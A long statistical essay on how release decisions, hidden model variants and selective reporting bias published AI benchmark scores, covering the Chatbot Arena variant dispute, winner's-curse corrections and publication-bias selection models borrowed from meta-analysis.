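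Academic conference dates look much better on the second test, because organisers set them long in advance without regard to any one company's models. But they may have almost no effect on release. Baack and colleagues observe that developers now present their models mainly in press releases and company blogs instead of peer-reviewed papers. If a nearby conference raised the chance of release from 31% to 35%, and $\rho\sigma$ were 6, the average released score would differ by only half a point between models that finished near a conference and those that didn't. With 100 trained models split evenly between the two groups, the standard error of that difference would be about 3 points. An analyst would need around 14,000 trained models to detect the difference. A company's own product events probably affect release more, but the company can schedule them around a strong model.

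Regional legal delays mostly fail the first test. If a law delays a model in one region, the developer can still release it elsewhere, and its scores become public everywhere, so for capability estimates the model has passed the gate. Only a law that delayed the worldwide release would be useful. Such a law would probably apply to models above some level of compute or capability, and a rule that depends on capability cannot serve as an exclusion restriction. Comparing developers in different countries doesn't avoid the problem, because those developers also differ in their hardware, staff and training methods.

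Of the four, only an unexpected capacity shock has a reasonable chance of passing both tests. To use it, an analyst would need internal records of when each model finished training, how much hardware was available, and whether the developer had planned for the shortage.

### What a few dozen frontier models can support

Even with a perfect exclusion restriction, the correction needs enough models to be more accurate than the plain average of the released scores. In the hardware example with 100 trained models, the corrected average had a standard error of 5.3 points. With only 40 trained models, about 13 of them released, the standard error would be about 8.4 points. In that case the plain average would typically be wrong by about 6.3 points, from a bias of 5.8 points and a smaller random error. The correction would start to be more accurate at around 80 trained models from one developer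 with a stable release policy.

With 40 models, the analyst couldn't even tell whether the gate was mainly a floor or a ceiling. The estimate of $\rho\sigma$ would have a standard error of at least 7.6, so if the true value were 6, a typical 95% interval would run from about −9 to 21. That interval would rule out almost none of the possible values, because $\sigma$ is 10 in this population and $\rho$ must be between −1 and 1, so the analyst already knew that $\rho\sigma$ was between −10 and 10.

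Pooling models from several developers would increase the sample, but it only helps if the developers select models in similar ways. Giving each developer its own $\rho$ would divide the data into small groups again. Counting snapshots of the same training run as separate models would not help much either, because they share most of their unexplained capability and usually get the same release decision.

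With data on a few dozen released frontier models, an analyst can estimate an average and perhaps a single trend line, as long as the results are presented as descriptions of released models. The same data are not enough to estimate $\rho$ too. To draw conclusions beyond released models, the analyst has to take the strength of selection from another source, such as a developer's internal records or an explicit assumption.

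## Lucky test scores and hidden model variants

A customer choosing between released models needs to know each model's true capability, meaning the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. Published scores come from a limited number of tasks, so a model may do well partly by luck. Good and bad luck would average out if developers reported every score, but models with lucky scores are more likely to pass a release gate, which makes published scores too high on average.

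### When the gate acts on a noisy score

A measured score can be written as $Y = \theta + e$, where $\theta$ is true capability and $e$ is a random error that averages zero. The truncation formulas above leave out this error. In this example, the error has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the developer releases every model with a measured score above 155.

| True capability | Chance of passing | Average score if it passes | Overstatement |
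|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5% | 156.2 | 6.2 |
| 155 | 50% | 157.4 | 2.4 |
| 160 | 95% | 160.3 | 0.3 |
| 165 | nearly 100% | 165.0 | 0.0 |

Models well above the floor pass with or without luck, so their scores are almost unbiased. Models at or below the floor pass only when luck raises their scores, so their published scores are too high. Across the invented population, with mean 150 and standard deviation 10, the released scores are about 1 point too high on average. A ceiling gate biases scores downward, because a model whose true capability is exactly at the ceiling passes only if bad luck lowers its score. The published score of such a model is 2.4 points too low on average.

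An analyst who knew the mean and spread of all trained models could correct each score by shrinkage, which moves it part of the way towards the mean. Errors cause about 8% of the variance in measured scores here, so on average 8% of a score's distance from the mean of 150 is luck. A model that scored 175 has an expected true capability of 172.9. The gate doesn't change this calculation, because a score of 175 already implies that the model cleared 155. But the analyst needs the mean over all trained models, and only released models' scores are reported. Shrinking towards the average released score, about 162, would raise a score of 156 when it should be lowered.

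A developer can avoid the bias by making the release decision on one set of tests and publishing results from another, as long as the errors on the two are unrelated.

### The best of several variants

The bias grows when a developer privately tests several versions of a model and reports only the best score. On a benchmark of $N$ tasks, the score of a model with true accuracy $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, which is 1.8 percentage points for 500 tasks and 80% accuracy. If ten equally good variants have independent errors, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or 2.8 points, too high, so the developer would report about 82.8% instead of 80%.

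A score chosen because it was high tends to overstate true performance. This is called the winner's curse, which economists know from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

Variants of one model usually take the same test, so their errors are not independent. If the 500 tasks happen to suit one variant, they probably suit its siblings too. Shared luck raises all ten scores together, and choosing the best one adds nothing to it. When each pair of variants has an error correlation of $\rho$, the expected overstatement is

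$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_k \times \text{standard error},$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement for ten variants falls from 2.8 to 1.9 points.

| Hidden variants tested | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 27 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
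| 50 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

The table gives the overstatement in percentage points. An outsider who sees a score of 82.8% usually doesn't know which row or column applies, so the right deduction could be anything from zero to 4 points.

The table also assumes that the variants are equally good. If they differ, the variant with the highest score tends to be better than average, so part of its lead is real. Suppose the variants' true scores have standard deviation $\sigma_t$ and their independent errors have standard deviation $\sigma_e$. The best measured score is on average $m_k\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}$ above the variants' mean. A share $\sigma_e^2/(\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2)$ of that lead is luck, and the rest is true capability.

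Picking a different variant for each benchmark inflates scores more than picking one variant for all of them. Suppose a developer reports five benchmarks of 500 tasks each and has ten equally good variants with independent errors. If it picks the variant with the best average, the reported average is 1.2 points too high. If it picks the best variant on each benchmark separately, each score and the average are 2.8 points too high. When the variants also have different strengths, the published scores don't describe any single model. Meta apparently did something like this with Llama 4. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

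### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of hidden variants comes from Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 400 points above another is expected to win ten votes against it for every one it loses.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected 5,864 of these contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They traced 27 private models to Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release and 10 to Google. A separate leaderboard for image tasks had another 16 from Meta. The team disclosed that several of its members worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies. They had no access to the private models' scores, and the 27 models may not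 all have been candidates for the same release, so they couldn't determine from the count alone how much Meta gained.

Singh and colleagues estimated the possible gain by simulating a family of variants with an average rating of 1200. The text of their paper gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but a summary box gives 100 points from only ten. LMArena's organisers rejected the larger figure in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that the result depended entirely on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The organisers' own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they added that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with luck, and argued that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's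 purpose.

An appendix to the revised paper separates the two effects, and its numbers are much closer to the organisers'. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. For 50 identical variants, Singh and colleagues calculate an overstatement of 17.7 points, but the approximation they used is too high for so few variants. The exact expected maximum is 14 points, close to the organisers' 11. If the variants' true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20, they calculate a gain of about 56 points. The exact figure is about 47, of which 43 are real and 4 are luck.

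Most of the dispute is therefore about whether choosing a better variant counts as bias. The choice does not bias an estimate of the released model's true rating, because that model really would win more votes, but it matters when comparing what two developers typically produce. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues showed that a weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one if only the weaker family's developer tested several variants.

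The 43 points are also real only as a measure of Arena voters' preference for the chosen variant, which may suit their tastes without being more capable at anything else. Singh and colleagues found that increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result doesn't carry over to human votes because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI model. However large the effect of voters' tastes is, collecting more votes from the same public would not remove it.

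Besides the simulation, Singh and colleagues ran two small live tests. In the first, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise, but such noise causes the winner's curse. A developer with both results should estimate the model's rating at about 1060, while one that published only the better result would report 1069. The second test compared two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which received 1059 and 1097. If the published intervals are 95% intervals, this gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably real.

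The organisers' main remedy is to collect more votes after release. LMArena argued that the bias soon disappears as fresh votes come in, and promised to mark some scores as provisional until a model had 2,000 fresh votes. How quickly the bias disappears depends on whether the old votes still count. If 3,000 votes from the selection stage stay in the calculation, adding 2,000 fresh ones cuts a 14-point overstatement only to about 9. A rating from the fresh votes alone would have no such bias. The site's policy as of April 2026 (Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*) still lets developers test several private variants and receive the results privately. Scores are preliminary until the model has collected "enough fresh votes" after its release.

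### How many hidden variants a lead can withstand

Fresh data are not always available, and outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tested or how closely the variants' scores are correlated. Yang and Chen (2026) explain in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that the right deduction depends on both, so no fixed correction works. A correction that assumes independent variants will usually be too large. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the error probability by the number of variants, is valid for any correlation but can be much stricter than necessary.

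They instead ask how many variants a developer could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing. Suppose it tested $k$ variants and published the best, which leads a fixed competitor by $z$ standard errors. Yang and Chen consider the case most favourable to a false lead, in which every variant is exactly as good as the competitor. (A weaker variant would be less likely to come out on top by luck, and a stronger one would make the developer's claim true.) The probability of a lead of at least $z$ is then

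$$Q_k(z; r) = E_H\!\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{z-\sqrt{r}\,H}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)^{k}\right], \qquad r = 1-\frac{1-\rho_w}{2(1-\rho_b)}.$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the correlation between two variants' scores, $\rho_b$ is the correlation between a variant's score and the competitor's, and $r$ is the resulting correlation between two variants' leads. $H$ is a standard normal variable representing the luck all the leads share. Once $H$ is fixed, the leads are independent, so the $k$th power is the probability that all of them stay below $z$. One minus that power is the probability that at least one reaches $z$, and the formula averages this over $H$. The leads are correlated even if all the scores are independent, because each lead is a variant's score minus the same competitor's score.

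With a single variant, a lead must exceed 1.64 standard errors to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. The next table shows the required lead for 27 variants, the number traced to Meta, when $\rho_b$ is 0.5.

| Correlation between variants | Lead required (standard errors) | Equivalent number of independent variants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
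| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

Bonferroni would require 2.90 in every row.

Reversing the calculation gives a sensitivity curve that shows, for each assumed correlation, the largest number of hidden variants for which the lead still passes the test. Yang and Chen illustrate it with the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models on six benchmarks. This model led its nearest rival from another developer by about 1 percentage point, or 2.61 standard errors.

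| Lowest correlation between any two variants | Variants the lead can withstand | After allowing for estimated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

In the second row, the lead is convincing if the developer tested no more than 17 variants and every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56. If the developer tested 27, a correlation of 0.56 would not be enough. The curve does not estimate how many variants the developer tested. The last column is stricter because the analyst has to estimate the lead's standard error and the correlation with the competitor from the winner's own results, which selection may also have distorted. In that column, 27 variants would need a correlation of at least 0.85 for the lead to be convincing.

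The correlation must be the minimum over all pairs of variants, not the average. Twenty near-copies and one very different variant would have a high average correlation, but the different one would still add another chance at a lucky score.

The method tests whether a lead is real but does not produce a corrected score. Passing the test supports the claim that at least one of the developer's variants beats the competitor, though that variant may not be the published one. The method also requires a fixed set of variants, so its guarantee no longer holds if the developer used its benchmark results to decide what to train next. Outsiders cannot check whether that happened either, so Yang and Chen describe all their verdicts on public leaderboards as conditional.

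### Which correlation to use

Yang and Chen show that pooling questions across benchmarks, the obvious way to estimate a plausible correlation from the answers of related public models, can give the wrong number. They trained five variants of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on MMLU (14,042 questions from 57 subjects) and GSM8K (1,319 mathematics problems). Pooling all the questions gave a correlation of 0.90 between variants. But a leaderboard that averages the two benchmark scores weights them equally, and the smaller benchmark has much more random error. GSM8K supplied under 9% of the questions but about 91% of the variance in the average score. The variants agreed much less on GSM8K than on MMLU, and the correlation between their average scores was only 0.46.

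The size of the correction depends heavily on the correlation. In the example with ten variants and a standard error of 1.8 points, the winner's score would be 0.9 points too high at a correlation of 0.90 and 2.0 points too high at 0.46.

The answer also depends on which parts of the test the analyst treats as random. The correlation of 0.46 assumes new questions from the same mix of subjects. When Yang and Chen instead let the mix vary by resampling whole MMLU subjects, the correlation rose to 0.92. An extra law section, for example, would help or hurt all five variants together. An analyst who wants to know how the model does on this benchmark's subjects would use the lower figure, and one interested in broader knowledge might prefer the higher one.

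The correlation also depends on the training method. In four other groups of variants trained on example answers, the typical correlation between average scores was between 0.42 and 0.58. In a group trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, it was 0.81. These are small open models, and a frontier developer's hidden variants could be more similar or less similar to each other. On Chatbot Arena, where each variant gets its own prompts and voters, Yang and Chen found correlations close to zero between models from the same developer. The same number of hidden variants therefore distorts a Chatbot Arena score more, relative to its standard error, than a score on a fixed set of questions.

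The number of hidden variants hardly matters for most small leads. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if its developer had tested only one variant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Ordinary sampling error therefore already undermines most claims based on a single step in the ranking. Neighbours may still differ in capability, and models far apart in the ranking may well differ clearly.

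Three leads passed, but the smallest no longer did if the developer was assumed to have tested three or more variants. Another was the top model's lead in the table above. The third passed even the Bonferroni correction for 27 variants, but the sensitivity curve didn't apply to it at a variant correlation of 0.56 because the two models' scores were too closely correlated.

### Correcting the top of a visible leaderboard

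Leaderboards also cause a winner's curse, even if every developer submits only one model. The leader's score is the highest of many noisy scores, so it is probably too high. Outsiders can estimate this bias better than the bias from hidden variants, because they can see the competing entries. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate the overstatement in *SOTA or Luck?* using the m-out-of-N bootstrap.

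The analyst starts with a table of every model's result on each of the $N$ tasks, then draws $m$ tasks at random, with replacement, and ranks the models on those tasks alone. The winner of this smaller test has usually been lucky, and the analyst measures its luck by subtracting its score on the full benchmark from its score on the smaller test. After thousands of repetitions, the analyst averages these differences and multiplies the result by $\sqrt{m/N}$, because scores on the full benchmark are less noisy. Each draw keeps all the models' results on a task together, so the estimate reflects correlations between models and the analyst doesn't have to assume a value for them.

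Drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark contains is important when models are nearly tied. The observed gaps between such models are mostly luck, but an ordinary bootstrap with $N$ tasks would treat them as real. In a smaller draw, random error is large compared with those gaps, so the models behave as if they were tied. Xu and colleagues proved that the correction removes the main part of the bias as the number of tasks grows, if the models fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between groups. Real models don't fall into such groups, so the correction's performance on actual benchmarks matters more than the proof.

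The method was applied to a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix problems in real software. The snapshot had 173 entries and 500 tasks, and two entries shared first place with 79.2%. In draws of 268 tasks, the winners scored on average about 1.2 points above their own full results. Scaled to all 500 tasks, this is an overstatement of 0.9 points, so the corrected top score is 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

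An entry on SWE-bench Verified combines a language model with software that lets it work on code. Both leading entries used Claude 4.5 Opus, as did another that scored 76.8%. The correction applies to the combination's score, and someone interested in the language model alone would also have to account for the choice of software.

Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest benchmarks, with 805 and 988 tasks, needed corrections of about half a point or less, while the largest correction was for a benchmark with only 50 tasks. If the groups are equally good, as assumed earlier, halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks.

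Xu and colleagues tested the method by splitting each benchmark in half at random. They chose the winner on one half and scored it again on the other, where it had no selection advantage. Over 200 splits per benchmark, the correction reduced the average size of the bias from 2.38 points to 0.73. Halving the number of tasks makes the bias larger than on the full benchmark. In a simulation with known true scores, modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the correction cut the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21.

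The typical error for an individual winner fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The correction removes most of the bias but cannot show whether a particular winner was lucky. Xu and colleagues warn that it can overcorrect when the true differences between models are about as large as the random error.

The method's main weakness for a release gate is that it needs a fixed and visible pool of models. If a leaderboard had only one entry, that entry would win every draw, and its average score over the draws would equal its full score. The bootstrap would therefore subtract nothing, even if the developer had picked the entry from ten hidden variants and its score was 2.8 points too high. On a full leaderboard, the method corrects for selection among the listed entries but not for any earlier private selection. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting as a separate source of bias.

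### Luck and the models never shown

If a developer disclosed the task-by-task results of all its variants, outsiders could include them in the bootstrap. Independent testers can also rerun a released model on new tasks, which removes the luck from the original selection and can provide evidence about the gate. Either would improve the estimate for the reported model, but correcting for luck does not show how capable the developer's undisclosed models are.

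In the population with a measured floor of 155 and an error of 3 points, the released scores average 161.8, while the true average of all trained models is 150. A perfect correction for luck would lower the released average only to 160.8, because the rest of the gap comes from the gate selecting models that really were better. If the developer also had a ceiling and held back a model with a true capability of 175, correcting the other models' published scores would not reveal it.

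## Estimating the gate from the reported scores

In medicine and the social sciences, journals favour striking results, and researchers often don't submit the rest. Statisticians have built models that estimate how a result's chance of publication depends on its value. An analyst with independent re-tests of released AI models could try to estimate a release gate in the same way. This approach can detect a gate that let models through because their scores were lucky, but not one that selected them for their true capability.

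### From the file drawer to selection models

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the problem in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (1979). In the extreme case he described, journals print the 5% of studies that found a non-existent effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in file drawers. He then calculated how many hidden studies with an average result of zero it would take to make a published finding unconvincing. If $k$ published studies have z-scores (estimates divided by their standard errors) that add up to $S$, the number is

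$$X = \frac{S^2}{1.645^2} - k.$$

In one of Rosenthal's examples, it would take more than 3,200 hidden studies to overturn 94 published ones.

This number can be far too reassuring because it assumes that the hidden studies average zero. If journals take the most positive results, the rest average below zero. In the extreme case, 94 published flukes would have an average z-score of about 2.06, and by the formula, overturning them would take 13,800 hidden studies. Only 1,786 studies would be unpublished, yet they would cancel the published results completely. Yang and Chen modeled their count of hidden variants on Rosenthal's number, but they avoid this flaw by calculating how selection affects the highest score.

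*Infinite Diameter Confidence Sets in Hedges' Publication Bias Model* (2019) describes Larry Hedges's basic 1984 model of publication selection as a truncated normal curve, like the one for a sharp floor gate. In this model, journals publish every statistically significant result (by convention, one at least 1.96 standard errors from zero) and nothing else. In *Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis* (1992), Hedges replaced the single cut-off with a step function, so that weaker results also had some chance of being published.

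Suppose that study $i$ estimates an effect $x_i$ with standard error $s_i$, and that true effects vary around an average $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$. Without selection, $x_i$ would follow a normal curve $f_i$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $s_i^2+\tau^2$. If $w(z)$ is the relative chance that a result with z-score $z$ appears, published results follow

$$f_i(x \mid \text{published}) = \frac{w(x/s_i)\,f_i(x)}{\int w(t/s_i)\,f_i(t)\,dt}.$$

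The analyst fixes the step boundaries in advance, as *Quantifying Selective Reporting and the Proteus Phenomenon for Multiple Datasets* explains, and estimates the step heights together with $\mu$ and $\tau$. Viechtbauer (2020) lists later versions. Dear and Begg set the boundaries from the data, and Vevea and Hedges (1995) let the average effect depend on study characteristics. An AI version could use this second extension to let the expected score depend on training date and compute, and would also need steps that go down at the top to allow for ceiling gates. A standard software package assumes by default that positive significant results are favoured, according to *Using selection models to assess sensitivity to publication bias*.

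These models work fairly well when there is enough data. In the simulations of *Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, two newer methods performed worse than Hedges's original approach. With few studies, the estimates are rough. Viechtbauer fitted the step function to ten studies and estimated that a non-significant result was 2.8% as likely to appear as a significantly positive one, with a 95% interval from 0 to 8.7%. *Infinite Diameter Confidence Sets* proves that no method can guarantee a finite-length confidence interval for the parameters of Hedges's model.

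Some researchers with small samples assume the weights instead of estimating them. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of studies) of why people disparage innocent victims, tried several sets of assumed weights. The estimated effect was near zero assuming journals moderately favoured findings of disparagement, and it changed sign assuming they strongly favoured them. An analyst with a few dozen AI models would probably have to make similar assumptions.

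### Two ways to estimate the selection function

Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, worked out which data would determine the selection function without an assumed shape. They describe a study by its z-score $z$ and its true effect $\omega$, also measured in standard errors. The study appears with probability $p(z)$, so published results have the density

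$$f(z \mid \omega, \text{published}) = \frac{p(z)\,\phi(z-\omega)}{E[p(Z) \mid \omega]}.$$

An analyst who knows $p$ can correct a result by finding the true effect for which that result would be the median published result. In the running example, journals publish all significant results and 10% of the others. The correction then lowers a result two standard errors above zero to about 0.7 standard errors, lowers one at three to 2.8, and hardly changes one at four.

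To estimate $p$, Andrews and Kasy first use systematic replications, in which other researchers repeat a whole set of published experiments on new samples and report every outcome. Suppose that each replication is as precise as the original. Both measure the same effect with the same amount of noise, so before selection the pair "original $b$, replication $a$" is exactly as likely as "original $a$, replication $b$". Selection acts only on the original. Any imbalance between the two kinds of pair must therefore come from the selection function:

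$$\frac{f(b,a)}{f(a,b)} = \frac{p(b)}{p(a)}.$$

If pairs that go from significant to non-significant outnumber the reverse by 30 to 1, significant results are 30 times as likely to be reported as non-significant ones. If the replications differ in precision from the original studies, the analyst can adjust for that.

A high rate of failed replications does not prove selection. Andrews and Kasy show that even if journals published everything, the share of significant results that replicate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 100%, depending on how large the true effects are. The evidence for selection is that, when the original study and its replication are equally precise, a significant original with an insignificant replication is more common than the reverse.

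The other method needs no replications, but it assumes that the size of the true effect is unrelated to a study's standard error. Without selection, the results of imprecise studies would then look like those of precise studies with added noise. Selection for significance makes the published imprecise studies show larger effects on average, because they need larger estimates to reach significance. The way published estimates change with the standard error determines $p$.

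Andrews and Kasy applied both methods to 18 laboratory experiments in economics and 73 in psychology. The table shows how likely a result is to be published relative to one that is significant at the 5% level, with standard errors in brackets.

| Field and type of result | From replications | From standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, not significant at 5% | 0.029 (0.028) | 0.038 (0.051) |
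| Psychology, not significant at 10% | 0.009 (0.005) | 0.017 (0.009) |
| Psychology, significant at 10% but not at 5% | 0.205 (0.087) | 0.306 (0.135) |

Significant results in economics were thus more than 30 times as likely to appear as the others, and those in psychology more than 100 times as likely as results that missed even the 10% level. The two columns rely on different assumptions, so their agreement makes both more credible. However, the economics estimate combines the journals' choices with those of the replicators, who deliberately chose an important significant finding from each paper.

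The corrections were large. In economics, 12 of the 18 corrected 95% intervals included zero, compared with 2 of the originals. In psychology, the number of intervals that excluded zero fell from 62 to 28.

### How many results are missing

Both methods recover the selection function only up to scale. If journals halved every study's chance of publication, the published results would have the same distribution as before. The unknown scale doesn't affect the corrections to individual results, but it leaves the number of missing results undetermined.

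In Andrews and Kasy's running example, true effects have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If journals publish every significant result and 10% of the others, 100 published studies imply about 194 unpublished ones. If they publish half of the significant results and 5% of the others, the same 100 studies imply about 488. To choose between these numbers, the analyst has to assume a publication rate or find it in another source. Medical researchers can look in clinical trial registries, as *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting* (2021) proposes, but AI has no public registry of training runs.

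Researchers can, in theory, estimate the average true effect across all studies, published or not, without that count. Andrews and Kasy estimated it for the effect of the minimum wage on employment, using 1,000 estimates from 37 studies, and found an average about half as large as the uncorrected one. The equivalent for AI would be the average capability of all trained models. But this method requires at least some weak results, and an AI gate lets very few through. In the invented population, with a floor at a measured score of 155 and a test error of 3 points, a model with a true capability of 140 has about one chance in 3.5 million of passing. The released scores contain practically no information about models that weak, so an estimate of the overall average again depends on the assumed bell curve.

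### Re-evaluations as replications

For AI, the closest equivalent to a replication is an independent re-evaluation. Suppose an outside tester gives every released model new questions, with the same error of 3 points. The table compares two developers who each train 100 models from the invented population. One releases the models whose reported score exceeds 155. The other knows each model's true capability and releases those above 155, regardless of their reported scores.

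| | Floor on the reported score | Floor on true capability |
|---|---|---|
| Models released | 32 | 31 |
| Average reported score | 161.8 | 161.4 |
| Average re-evaluated score | 160.8 | 161.4 |
| Reported above 155, re-evaluated below | 6 | 3 |
| Reported below 155, re-evaluated above | 0 | 3 |

At the developer with a floor of 155 on reported scores, the average falls by 1 point on re-evaluation, and 6 of the 32 models drop below the floor. If the developer had released every model, about 6 others would have risen from below 155 to above it, so we can infer the gate from their absence. The fall in the average would be weak evidence on its own, since its standard error is about 0.7 points with 32 models.

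At the other developer, nothing falls back. As many models cross 155 in one direction as in the other, although the gate is just as strict and makes the released average 11.4 points too high as an estimate of the average over all trained models. The reason is visible in the formula for a pair of scores. If the chance of release $p(\theta)$ depends only on true capability $\theta$, which varies across trained models with density $g$, then the reported score $y$ and the re-evaluated score $y^r$ of released models have the joint density

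$$f(y,y^r) \propto \int h(y-\theta)\,h(y^r-\theta)\,p(\theta)\,g(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where $h$ is the density of the test error. Swapping $y$ and $y^r$ changes nothing. The method of Andrews and Kasy would find no selection and estimate the average over all trained models at 161.4 instead of 150.

Andrews and Kasy also consider selection that depends on both the result and the true effect. They show that replications still make it possible to correct the published results, but this does not recover the unpublished ones.

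Real gates are probably closer to the second developer's. Companies run many internal tests on a model, and their staff use it for months. Much of that evidence has errors unrelated to those in the published score. A gate based on danger or serving cost would also leave no imbalance between first and second scores. A fall-back doesn't prove that a developer withheld whole models, because reporting the best of several variants also produces one.

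The crossing counts also require a known threshold. Psychology has a well-known threshold at 1.96 standard errors. AI developers have no common threshold, but zero improvement is a natural one for a developer that wants each model to beat the last. An analyst could therefore replace each score with the model's lead over its predecessor and compare the reported leads with the re-evaluated ones.

### What re-evaluations have found

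Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on one model from each of eight developers and compared the results with the reported scores. No reported score differed significantly from Epoch AI's. GPT-5, for example, scored 85.7% in OpenAI's report and 84.5% in Epoch AI's run, which had a standard error of 2.2 points.

This is good evidence against large exaggerations on that benchmark, but smaller ones are possible. Seven of the eight scores came from the developers, and those seven are 1.1 points higher on average than Epoch AI's. None of the seven differences is significant alone, but they are so similar that their average is about three standard errors above zero. Either luck or test settings that suited the developers' models could explain an excess of this size.

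Epoch AI also used the same 198 questions as the developers. If those questions happened to suit a model, they would raise its score both times, so the score would not drop on the second test. Andrews and Kasy's method needs a replication with independent errors, which for a benchmark would mean new questions of the same kind.

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a research fellowship project, made a broader comparison and found a larger gap. Across 194 pairs of self-reported and independent scores, the self-reported ones were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6), and the excess was similar for American and Chinese companies. But according to SPAR's *How We Built This*, the test methods differed or were uncertain for some pairs. That page also calls a gap of 0.2 points typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0.

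Differences in method can easily produce gaps of this size. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the software through which a model works on code moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to evaluation settings. An analyst who assumed the higher score was lucky would infer a gate that may not exist.

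**Benchmarks chosen for their expected scores.** If a developer picks benchmarks that it expects to suit its model, rerunning them will confirm the scores. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI (2026), a US government centre that tests AI models, reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond result. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months on its own suite, which it had committed to in advance. On PortBench, a private test of moving software between programming languages, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

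The same pattern may not hold across the industry. Ho and colleagues fitted their capability index once to nine benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had reported results, and once to ten on which none had. They found no statistically significant evidence that developers report strategically or optimise for the benchmarks they report, but with so few benchmarks, a moderate effect could go undetected.

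Re-evaluations are also scarce. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and found that only 8 included any third-party test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, evaluate models after deployment. Models that stayed inside a company get no second score unless someone with access tests them there.

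### Benchmarks of different sizes

Andrews and Kasy's other method could use differences in benchmark size. A score of 60% has a standard error of 8.9 points on a 30-question test and 1.5 points on a 1,000-question test. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% on many benchmarks of both sizes, and its developer reports only the scores above 60%. The reported scores would average about 67% on the small benchmarks and 61% on the large ones. Both averages would be 60% without selective reporting, so the difference between them shows that the scores were selected.

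The noise on small tests is large enough. AIME 2024, a mathematics test often used for AI, has 30 problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on this and two other mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points.

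However, the method requires that a benchmark's size be unrelated to how well models truly do on it. Difficult questions take experts a long time to write, so hard benchmarks may tend to be small. *Selection Bias, Vote Counting, and Money-Priming Effects* notes a similar problem in psychology, where researchers who recruit more participants when they expect a small effect create a link between effects and standard errors even without selection.

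Adjusting for difficulty can hide the bias the analyst is looking for. If luck raised every released model's score on a small benchmark by 2 points, an index that estimates difficulty from those scores would treat the benchmark as 2 points easier. And if a developer chooses benchmarks by expected score, the inflation comes from the model's real strengths, so it doesn't depend on the number of questions.

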